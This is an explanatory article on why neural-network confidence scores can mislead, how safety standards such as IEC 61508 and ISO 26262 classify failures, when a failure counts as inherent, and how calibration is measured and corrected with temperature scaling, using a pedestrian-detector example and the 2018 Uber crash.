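# Inherent limits of uncertainty estimation in neural networks and their treatment in safety engineering

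## How a network states its confidence and how engineers classify failures

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks now recognise objects in camera images, read medical scans and write text. Many also produce a number for how sure each output is. People who want to use a network where mistakes can cause injury would like to rely on that number, so that a car could slow down, or a machine could hand over to a person, whenever the number drops. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to produce such numbers. Safety engineering is an older discipline with its own standards and its own terms for kinds of failure. The two fields have had little to do with each other. In 2020, Aravantinos and Schlicht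 complained in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that researchers kept giving safety as the motive for work on uncertainty without explaining the connection.

One hypothetical example can illustrate both the terms for a network's confidence and those engineers use to classify failures. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, examines regions of each image from a car's forward-facing camera. When it reports a pedestrian in the car's path, a controller applies the brakes.

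### From scores to confidence

For each region of the image the detector picks one of three classes: pedestrian, cyclist, or background, which stands for everything else. A network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes is a classifier. Its last layer produces one raw score per class. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and is not yet a probability. The softmax formula turns the scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ into probabilities:

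$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{e^{a_1} + e^{a_2} + \dots + e^{a_n}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and 0.1 for background. Raising $e$ to each of these gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21. Dividing each by that total gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. These numbers are positive and sum to one, so they have the form of probabilities. The detector's answer is "pedestrian", and its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, is 0.66.

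An uncertainty estimate is a number a system reports to indicate how likely its output is to be wrong. The simplest is one minus the confidence, here 0.34. Aravantinos and Schlicht list others, such as the variance of the probabilities or the gap between the top two, which is 0.42 in the example. A small gap indicates doubt. All of these estimates are computed from the same softmax output, so they contain no other information that could correct it if it is misleading.

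Softmax confidence can mislead because it depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting ten from each score in the example gives −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, but the confidence is still 0.66. An image with high scores for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as an image with very low scores for every class. Doubling the original scores to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2 raises the confidence to 0.86, although the ranking of the classes, and so the answer, stays the same.

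A person has labeled each training image with one correct class. Training treats this label as a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. If the image shows a pedestrian, the original scores give a penalty of 0.42 and the doubled scores 0.15. The penalty reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite scores produce. So even after the network ranks the right class first, training can keep lowering the penalty by making the scores more extreme. Aravantinos and Schlicht attribute classifiers' overconfidence to these all-or-nothing targets.

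Single labels do no harm when the network cannot tell the training images apart. If 70 of 100 such images carry the label "pedestrian", the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.70, which is the true share. But a network flexible enough to separate every training image from every other can fit each label individually, and then nothing in the training data penalises a probability close to 1. Rudner and Toner (2024) similarly write in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the usual penalty discourages confident mistakes on the training data to some extent but does not necessarily produce trustworthy probabilities. A developer has to measure whether stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers, a property that researchers call calibration.

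A network may also receive inputs that belong to no class. Rudner and Toner give the example of a network that reads handwritten postal codes and is given a page with a squashed bug on it. Softmax still divides a total probability of one among the ten digits. Developers could add an eleventh option, "none of the above", but the network would have to learn it from examples, and developers rarely have data that represent everything a digit is not. The pedestrian detector's background class has the same weakness, because the network learned it from particular walls, trees and road surfaces, and a fallen mattress may resemble none of them.

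### Hazard, fault, error and failure

Safety engineers start from a possible injury and work back to its causes. Their main general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic systems that perform a safety task, from emergency shut-down equipment to railway signals. Car makers use an adaptation, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (second edition, 2018). Both standards deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs.

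The vocabulary part of the general standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, including indirect damage through property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, finds "potential source" hopelessly vague and suggests it is more usable to read a hazard as a state in which many of the causes of an accident are already present, so that one or two more would bring about the harm. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) notes in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* that ISO 26262 narrows the term to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or behaviour that the design did not intend.

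The remaining three terms, fault, error and failure, describe a chain. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one. A failure occurs when the unit can no longer perform its required function. For example, a cracked solder joint in a camera is a fault. It turns part of the picture black, which is an error, and if the camera can no longer deliver a usable image, it has failed. The failed camera is then a fault in the braking system, so the chain repeats one level up.

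Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a different standard, in which an error can be a human action and comes before the fault. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that "error" has another meaning in machine learning, where it measures how far a learned function is from the one it should approximate.

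### Two categories of failure

The IEC divides all failures of a safety-related system into two categories. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as wear or corrosion. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Repairing the unit without such a change usually leaves the cause in place, and anyone who recreates the cause can reproduce the failure.

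ISO 26262 uses the same two categories and defines systematic failures in almost the same terms. According to Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, the standard defines random hardware failures as those that occur unintentionally during the life of a hardware element and follow a probability distribution.

All software failures are systematic, because a program does not wear out. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program access the same stored value at the wrong moment. The failure has a definite cause in the design, though it may look erratic to a user. Hardware can fail in either way, since a chip can age or an engineer can specify the wrong one.

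IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, reproduces a wider ISO definition of "random" failure that also includes human slips from stress or tiredness. The entry describes systematic failures as those that occur with probability 1 once certain conditions hold.

### Rates for hardware, procedures for software

The two categories call for different kinds of evidence. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but relays of one type degrade in similar ways, and equipment with many parts fails at a fairly steady overall rate. Engineers can therefore run many units, count the failures and use the result in calculations. Such a count isn't useful for software because, as Aravantinos and Schlicht observe, once a test has exposed a systematic failure, engineers can reproduce it and have no acceptable reason to leave it unfixed. The remaining concern is failures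 that nobody has found. IEC holds that their rate is hard to predict accurately with statistics because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

Systematic failures also came to dominate. According to IEC (2022), designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but later had to consider systematic ones as systems became more complex. The same overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation and 6% to installation and commissioning. The cause was therefore present before the system entered service in roughly two-thirds of the cases. The sample is small, but Van Eikema Hommes reports the same pattern for software, where most accidents stem from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes.

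IEC 61508 deals with both categories through the safety integrity level, or SIL, a grade from 1 to 4 that belongs to a safety function. A safety function is a specific protective task. IEC offers the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The more risk the function has to remove, the higher its SIL. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, sets out the target figures:

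| SIL | Probability of failure per demand (low-demand use) | Probability of dangerous failure per hour (high-demand or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

Low demand means that the function has to act no more than once a year, a definition the British regulator HSE also uses. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A function that fails on one demand in 10,000 and has one demand a year fails about once in 10,000 years, or once in 100 million hours.

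No test programme of ordinary length can confirm a figure like that for software. Redmill explains that the SIL therefore also sets how rigorous the development must be. SIL 1 requires sound basic practice, including documented decisions, thorough checking and independent assessment, and each higher level adds to it. ISO 26262 works similarly, with four automotive levels from A (least strict) to D (strictest). For software at level A, it highly recommends measuring what share of the program's statements the tests execute. At level D, it highly recommends a stricter measure, which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

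Experts use their judgement to choose the procedures for each level, and Redmill stresses that following them faithfully neither guarantees the target failure rate nor proves that a system has met it.

### A missed pedestrian

On a wet evening, a person in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van. A vehicle's detector assigns scores of 0.5 to pedestrian, −1.0 to cyclist and 4.0 to background. Softmax converts these scores into a confidence of 0.96 in "background", so the controller does not brake.

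In IEC's terms the detector has made an error, since the computed value is "background" and the true one is "pedestrian". Whether the error harms anyone depends on the rest of the car and on the street. If the person stops at the kerb, the car doesn't need to brake. If the detector gets the next image right a thirtieth of a second later, a car at 50 km/h has moved less than half a metre. A radar might detect the person independently, or the driver might brake. The error becomes dangerous when the person stays in the car's path, the detector keeps missing them and nothing else stops the car.

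Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that only an entire system can be safe or unsafe, not a neural network on its own. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole vehicle and derive safety goals from them, then divide those goals into requirements for individual parts, including the network. The network's requirement has to be specific because a missed pedestrian, a missed cyclist and a car mistaken for a pedestrian have different consequences on the road, and a single accuracy score lumps them together. A false alarm can also be dangerous if the car brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

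The stated confidence matters here because the controller could have used it. If the network had given "background" a confidence of 0.40, the car might have slowed down and waited for a clearer image, but at 0.96 the car had no reason to.

After a collision, investigators would classify the failure by its cause. If a failing memory chip had corrupted one of the network's weights, they would record a random hardware failure. They would record a systematic failure if a programmer had swapped the red and blue channels of the image, or if the company had promised that the system worked at dusk but collected only daylight images for training.

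Suppose they find that the hardware works, the code matches the design, the training images include wet evenings, the labels are right and the detector passed every test its developers set. The miss would still be unsurprising. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a camera image can itself be ambiguous in rain or poor light, that learning methods make more mistakes in less common situations, and that perception systems built this way will never be perfect. Delseny and colleagues attribute part of the imperfection to learning itself, because the chosen family of functions may not contain the right one, the training data are only a sample, and the training procedure may stop short of the best fit.

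Van Eikema Hommes had already worried that defining hazards by malfunction could overlook accidents in which every component performs as intended. The two categories raise a similar difficulty, because this failure does not clearly fit either one. A random hardware failure requires something to degrade, and nothing did. A systematic failure requires a deterministic cause that some change would remove. IEC's examples of such causes are human errors, and the investigators found no human error.

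## What it means for a failure to be inherent

An inherent failure is one that correct development would not remove. The missed pedestrian seems to be an example, since nobody had done anything wrong, but the claim is incomplete until someone states what the developers have to hold fixed. A failure that survives every choice of network may disappear once the car has a second sensor. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) separates safety problems caused by the difficulty of the task from those caused by a particular learning technique. This division is useful but too coarse, because people use "inherent" for several claims that each need different evidence. They may mean that the task is ambiguous, that the data are too few, that the method is at fault, that no algorithm could find a better network, or that the remedy costs too much.

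### An ambiguous task

Suppose a crude detector has to tell pedestrians from roadside posts, and it receives only one number per object, the measured width. Posts average 30 cm and pedestrians 50 cm. Both widths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the two kinds of object are equally common. The set-up follows an academic example by two railway safety engineers, Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, who left the numbers open. The detector answers "pedestrian" whenever the width exceeds a threshold $z$. Its two error rates are

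$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - 30}{10}\right), \qquad \beta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - 50}{10}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of posts it takes for pedestrians, $\beta$ is the share of pedestrians it takes for posts, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With the threshold at 40 cm, both rates are 15.9%. Lowering it to 30 cm cuts the missed pedestrians to 2.3%, but then half the posts cause a false alarm and the overall error rate rises to 26%.

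No rule that uses width alone can get below 15.9% overall. This floor is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach from the given inputs, even one that knows the true probabilities. Such a predictor picks the most probable class for each input $x$ and is wrong with whatever probability is left over:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x)\,\big]$$

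Ambiguity explains a network's errors, but not its misplaced confidence. For an object 45 cm wide, the true probability of a pedestrian is 0.73. A predictor that reported this probability and labelled every such object a pedestrian would be wrong 27% of the time. If a network reports 0.99 for the same objects, the overlap between posts and pedestrians does not explain the excess confidence.

Showing that a failure is inherent in this sense requires evidence that the same input occurs with different correct answers. If anyone does reliably better from the same input, including a person looking at the same camera image, the failure is not inherent.

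### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the true probabilities are known, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing them and could be reduced with more information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles what the word means.

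However, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift when the inputs change. If the crude detector also measured body heat, and heat separated the classes as well as width does and varied independently of it, the Bayes error would fall from 15.9% to 7.9%, even though the posts and pedestrians were the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely on two, and conclude that the distinction depends on the chosen inputs, outputs, family of models and probability distribution. A model with more inputs is also harder to fit and needs more data, so adding a feature turns part of the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

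Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use these two words for too many different things. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the uncertainty that a model would still have after unlimited data, and the model's present estimate of that remainder. These quantities can all differ. For example, a model with wrong assumptions may settle on probabilities that don't match the world however much data it gets. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead start from a decision and a loss function, which scores how bad each mistake is, and ask how far the expected loss would fall as data accumulate. How much of the uncertainty counts as reducible can therefore change with the loss function, the learning method and the policy for gathering data.

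No detector that receives only widths can have an error rate below 15.9%, so the Bayes error is not arbitrary. But the objection does mean that "irreducible" has no definite meaning unless the inputs are specified.

### Too little data

Real developers do not know the two width distributions and have to learn from examples, which may be consistent with several answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that assumes only that one class fills a rectangle and keeps every rectangle consistent with the training points. If the sides must run parallel to the axes, all the candidates may classify a new point the same way. If the rectangle may also be tilted, some candidates contain the point and others do not, and the data give no reason to prefer either group. Neural networks can represent far more shapes than rectangles. The candidates therefore probably include the right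 function, but they also include many wrong ones.

The test for whether a failure is inherent is to find two hypotheses that both fit the data and everything else the developers knew, but give different answers for the input in question. Any answer a learner gives is then wrong under at least one of them. A known fact that rules out either hypothesis refutes the claim that the failure is inherent.

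Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, every training example comes from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single example from region 1 would determine the bit, but no number of examples from region 0 provides any information about it. The uncertainty about labels in region 1 is epistemic rather than aleatoric, because anyone who knew the bit could predict them with certainty. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes.

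The result also holds approximately when the training data include a few examples from region 1. If these examples make up a share $\eta$ of the data, the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. On the road, an object that appears in one of every ten million camera frames has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million frames.

### A limit of the method

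A failure may also come from the type of network or the way developers train it. This may explain why ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, tend to assign very high confidence to inputs far from their training data. It may also explain instability, where a tiny change to the input flips the answer.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove a theorem about instability in ReLU networks of fixed size. They construct two-class problems and distributions of data for which three things hold with high probability, provided there are enough training and validation points:

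- Some network of the fixed size classifies every one of these points correctly.
- Every network of that size is unstable or inaccurate near some of the points. A change as small as one likes, to at most two of the input's coordinates, leaves the output at least 0.5 away from the correct value of 0 or 1.
- A network of a different size is correct on all the points and in a small neighbourhood around each.

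The second statement covers every network of the given size, so no training procedure can avoid the problem, including training on deliberately disturbed inputs. The mathematicians conclude only that instability may be curable if the size of the network is allowed to vary with the data, which any cure would require.

The theorem's assumptions limit its relevance to ordinary classifiers. Its problems are constructed, and the neighbourhood in which the better network is guaranteed to be correct shrinks with the fourth power of the number of data points. The number of points required also rises steeply with the size of the network. Ignoring an unspecified constant, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units needs about a million points, and one with ten such layers needs about $10^{30}$. Unless that constant is extraordinarily small, no real data set is large enough for the theorem to apply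 to a deep network.

A failure is inherent to a type of network only if, with the task and data held fixed, every possible network of that type fails and something outside the type succeeds. One network of that type without the failure refutes the claim that it is inherent. Showing that all existing networks fail isn't enough, because their developers may all have trained them in similar ways.

### A good network that no algorithm finds

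Proving that a good network exists does not supply a way to find it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, study the reconstruction of an image from incomplete measurements, as in a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan. The measurements are $y = Ax + e$, where $x$ is the unknown image, $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit. A standard method chooses among them by minimising a quantity such as

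$$\lambda \lVert x \rVert_1 + \lVert Ax - y \rVert_2$$

The first term favours images with few non-zero entries, and the second penalises disagreement with the measurements. The researchers ask whether an algorithm can train a network that carries out this minimisation. They assume that the algorithm receives only approximations of $A$ and $y$, accurate to as many digits as it requests.

Their first theorem establishes that a suitable network always exists. The second concerns finding it. For any whole number $K$ greater than 2, there is a class of such problems with the following properties:

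- No algorithm can produce a network accurate to $K$ digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits, but there is no limit to the amount of training data it may need.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ digits with a fixed number of training examples, which can be as small as one.

For example, an algorithm might have to find the solution of $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$ with the smallest $|x_1| + |x_2|$, where both coefficients are very close to 1. The solution is almost exactly (1, 0) if $a_1$ is slightly larger, and almost exactly (0, 1) if $a_2$ is. An algorithm that reads the coefficients digit by digit can't keep reading until they differ, because it would never stop if they were equal. If it stops before they differ, either coefficient could still be the larger. Any answer is then at least about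 0.7 from one of the two possible solutions, and guessing between them at random succeeds half the time.

Colbrook and colleagues also tested the barrier numerically, using two types of network, 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. In a class where even the first digit is unattainable, the errors were 0.30 and 0.26, and they did not change when the precision of the inputs rose from about three decimal places to nine. In a class with the barrier at the sixth digit, the errors were about 3 and 1.5 millionths, which would matter in few applications.

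The barrier also disappears if clearly different images of the expected kind always produce clearly different scanner measurements. An algorithm then exists that builds accurate and stable networks, and the researchers show that common MRI sampling schemes can meet this condition. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), which addresses a related imaging problem, also takes the theory to mean that algorithms can compute such networks under some conditions but not others.

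The theorem does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector, which picks one of three classes and does not need $K$ correct digits. Bastounis and colleagues prove a counterpart for networks that approximately minimise standard training penalties, again with a limit of one half for randomised algorithms, so the phenomenon is not limited to images. But these results concern specially constructed classes of problems, and they guarantee only that an algorithm fails somewhere in the class. They do not give a failure rate for an everyday classifier or cover its stated confidence.

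Calling a particular failure inherent on these grounds requires a proof that a good network exists, a proof that no algorithm can find it from the permitted data, and a reason to believe that the actual task belongs to the class the proofs cover. Years of unsuccessful attempts are not enough. An algorithm that succeeds on the task refutes the claim.

### Remedies nobody can afford or demonstrate

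In the talk *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook distinguishes a network that no algorithm can train from one that an algorithm can train only with prohibitively many samples. The second limit is a matter of resources. Safety engineers already accept that some risk remains when removing it would take disproportionate resources. Rueß and Burton cite the criterion that risk should be "as low as reasonably possible" and suggest a similar criterion for certainty.

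Sometimes the difficulty is in showing that a system is safe, rather than in fixing a failure. Braband and Schäbe estimate that justifying SIL 4 from a record of use alone would take 300 million failure-free hours, which a thousand vehicles running day and night would need 34 years to accumulate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of confidence in the argument that a system is safe. If a detector meets its requirement but no one can show that it does, the safety argument is inadequate even though the detector has not failed.

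Anyone who calls a failure inherent because a remedy is impractical should state the remedy's cost and the available budget, or how much evidence it would require and why nobody can collect it. The claim is wrong if there is a cheaper remedy or if a competitor has paid for the expensive one. This is the weakest use of "inherent" because the company making the claim usually sets the budget.

### Four hard cases

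If annotators confuse pedestrians and posts at random in one label out of ten, clear images of pedestrians still carry the right label nine times in ten, so with enough data the best answer remains "pedestrian". The network's confidence, however, will be about 0.90 when it should be close to 1. With little data, a flexible network may fit the wrong labels, and Braband and Schäbe warn that one point on the wrong side of the boundary can cause neighbouring points to be misclassified too. A consistent mistake is worse, because more labels of the same kind only reinforce it. If the annotators mark every wheelchair user as background, every learner will pick up that rule. Yet correcting the annotators' instructions removes the failure, which makes it systematic in the engineers' sense. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that some labels are ambiguous rather than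 wrong. If careful annotators disagree about a distant figure because the image doesn't show clearly what it is, relabelling will not help.

If fog is so thick that a camera records the same image with or without a pedestrian there, no predictor that relies on that image can tell the difference. The failure is inherent in the camera-only task, but designers decide whether to rely on a camera alone, and a radar or thermal sensor would change the task. Good calibration would not be enough to prevent the failure. If one such image in a hundred hides a pedestrian, the best possible predictor labels them all "background" with a confidence of 0.99, which is exactly right, and misses every pedestrian. The remedy is to change when the controller brakes. If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about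 0.001.

A failure on an object type absent from the training data is close to Young's construction. A detector trained without any fallen mattresses may get them wrong however many ordinary street scenes its developers add, though a few pictures of mattresses might be enough to fix this. The failure is therefore inherent relative to the data set but not to the task. It also counts as poor development if the developers should have thought of mattresses. Developers can fix any omission that somebody identifies, but they can't expect to fix them all, because public roads are what Rueß and Burton call an open context, an environment that nobody can specify completely and that contains conditions unknown at design time.

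On 18 March 2018 an experimental automated car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that Uber's 40 test vehicles had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the preceding year and a half. Ladkin also reports that the system had sensed the woman and treated her as an obstacle, but its classification kept changing and resetting in the five seconds before the collision. The fog defence therefore doesn't apply, because the sensors had registered something in the road. The unstable classification might reflect gaps in the training data or a weakness of the method, but neither explanation would settle whether the collision was inherent, because a car can brake for an obstacle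 without knowing what it is. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and its own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. Disabling Volvo's system and braking so late were both design choices. Even if no available classifier could have identified the woman reliably, Uber could have designed the rest of the car to allow for that.

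## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A car can allow for an unreliable classifier only if its designers know how far to trust the confidence that the classifier reports. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration by counting: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, let $\hat{Y}$ be the network's answer, $\hat{P}$ its confidence and $Y$ the correct label. The network is perfectly calibrated if

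$$\mathbb{P}(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This definition covers only the top answer. The controller in the fog example needed the probability of a pedestrian, which is often not the top answer. Suppose a detector assigns probabilities of 0.90 to background, 0.08 to cyclist and 0.02 to pedestrian for each of 1,000 images. If 900 of the images show background, 20 show a cyclist and 80 show a pedestrian, the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but pedestrians are four times as common as the detector predicted.

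Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, set out two stricter definitions that would expose this. Classwise calibration requires that, for every class $k$, inputs that receive probability $s$ for that class belong to it with frequency $s$. Joint calibration applies the same test to the whole list of probabilities at once:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid \text{the network outputs } s_1, \dots, s_K) = s_k \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

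Stricter definitions of calibration need more data. Sorting three probabilities into ten ranges each creates up to 1,000 combinations. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) concludes that such sorting cannot give an accurate estimate. Most studies therefore measure calibration only for the top answer, and the calibration errors quoted below are also for the top answer only.

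### Measuring the gap

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence. Researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

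$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 predictions that fall into four bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of total × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
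| 0.60 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06. The largest gap in any bin is 0.10. Guo and colleagues also report this second measure, for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

Merging the bins in pairs lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01 without changing any prediction. The lower two bins together have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.65, because underconfidence in one cancels overconfidence in the other. The upper two together have an average confidence of 0.894 and an accuracy of 0.881.

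Very small bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated network has confidence close to 0.80 on every image, chance alone moves the accuracy in a bin of 1,000 predictions about 0.01 away from 0.80 on average. The deviation is about 0.03 in a bin of 100 and about 0.10 in a bin of ten. Because the formula takes absolute values, deviations above and below 0.80 add up instead of cancelling out. A test with 1,000 images in 100 equal bins would therefore give this network an ECE of about 0.10.

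*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that small bins inflate the measured calibration error more for less accurate networks. In one family of networks, the more accurate ones looked either better or worse calibrated than the others, depending only on the number of bins. Some researchers now publish several versions of the measurement, as *Calibration in One Go* (2026) does for tests under changed conditions. Comparisons between studies remain rough because binning methods differ. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

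### Scoring rules

A network can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. If half of all images show a pedestrian, a detector that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one image from another. Scoring rules catch this. They give each prediction a penalty that depends on the reported probabilities $p_k$ and the actual label, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

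$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

The log loss (the usual training penalty) and the Brier score are both strictly proper, which means that the expected penalty is lowest only when the network reports the true probabilities. In the earlier example, 70% of the images that the network cannot tell apart show a pedestrian. With two classes, the two terms of the Brier score are equal, so this calculation counts only one. Reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, while reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25.

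The detector that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. Another detector, which reports 0.9 for half the images and 0.1 for the rest and is right about both frequencies, scores 0.09. Both have an ECE of zero. The difference comes from the power to tell cases apart, and the average penalty of a proper scoring rule splits in a way that makes this visible:

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

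Calibration loss measures how far stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies among inputs that receive the same output. Grouping loss arises when inputs with different true probabilities receive the same output. Irreducible loss comes from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcomes themselves. If the true probability is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, a detector that always reports 0.5 has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.09 under squared error.

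The true probabilities are known only in invented examples, so a score on real data can't be separated into the predictor's error and the difficulty of the task. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from the best possible predictor on a hard task or a poor predictor on an easy one. Scoring rules are useful for choosing between two networks on the same data, but they can't establish that the better one is good enough.

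### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for miscalibration leaves the trained network as it is and corrects its output:

1. The developers freeze the network's weights.
2. They run the network on labelled images that it did not train on, from the same source as the training data, and record the raw scores.
3. They divide every score by a single positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax formula.
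4. They pick the $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss on these images, and use it for every later input.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Suppose a two-class network's scores differ by 4 on every held-out image. Softmax then gives a confidence of 0.98, but only 88% of the answers are correct. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 halves the difference, which lowers the confidence to 0.88, matches the accuracy, and reduces the average log loss from 0.50 to 0.37.

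For the pedestrian the detector missed on the wet evening, the same temperature lowers the confidence in "background" from 0.96 to 0.80 and raises the probability of a pedestrian from 0.03 to 0.14. The detector still answers "background", because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Temperature scaling therefore can't improve accuracy, but it could lead a controller to brake if the controller acts on the probability of a pedestrian.

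### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Guo and colleagues tested networks on image and document datasets and found an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10% in most cases. The highest was 16.53%, for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26%. It also reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. LeNet, a much older five-layer design, had an ECE of only 4.85% on CIFAR-100 before any correction.

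Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, and so were networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, but one training run suggests a mechanism. Late in training, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network's confidence became less accurate even as it classified more images correctly, as one would expect if training keeps rewarding extreme scores after the answers are right.

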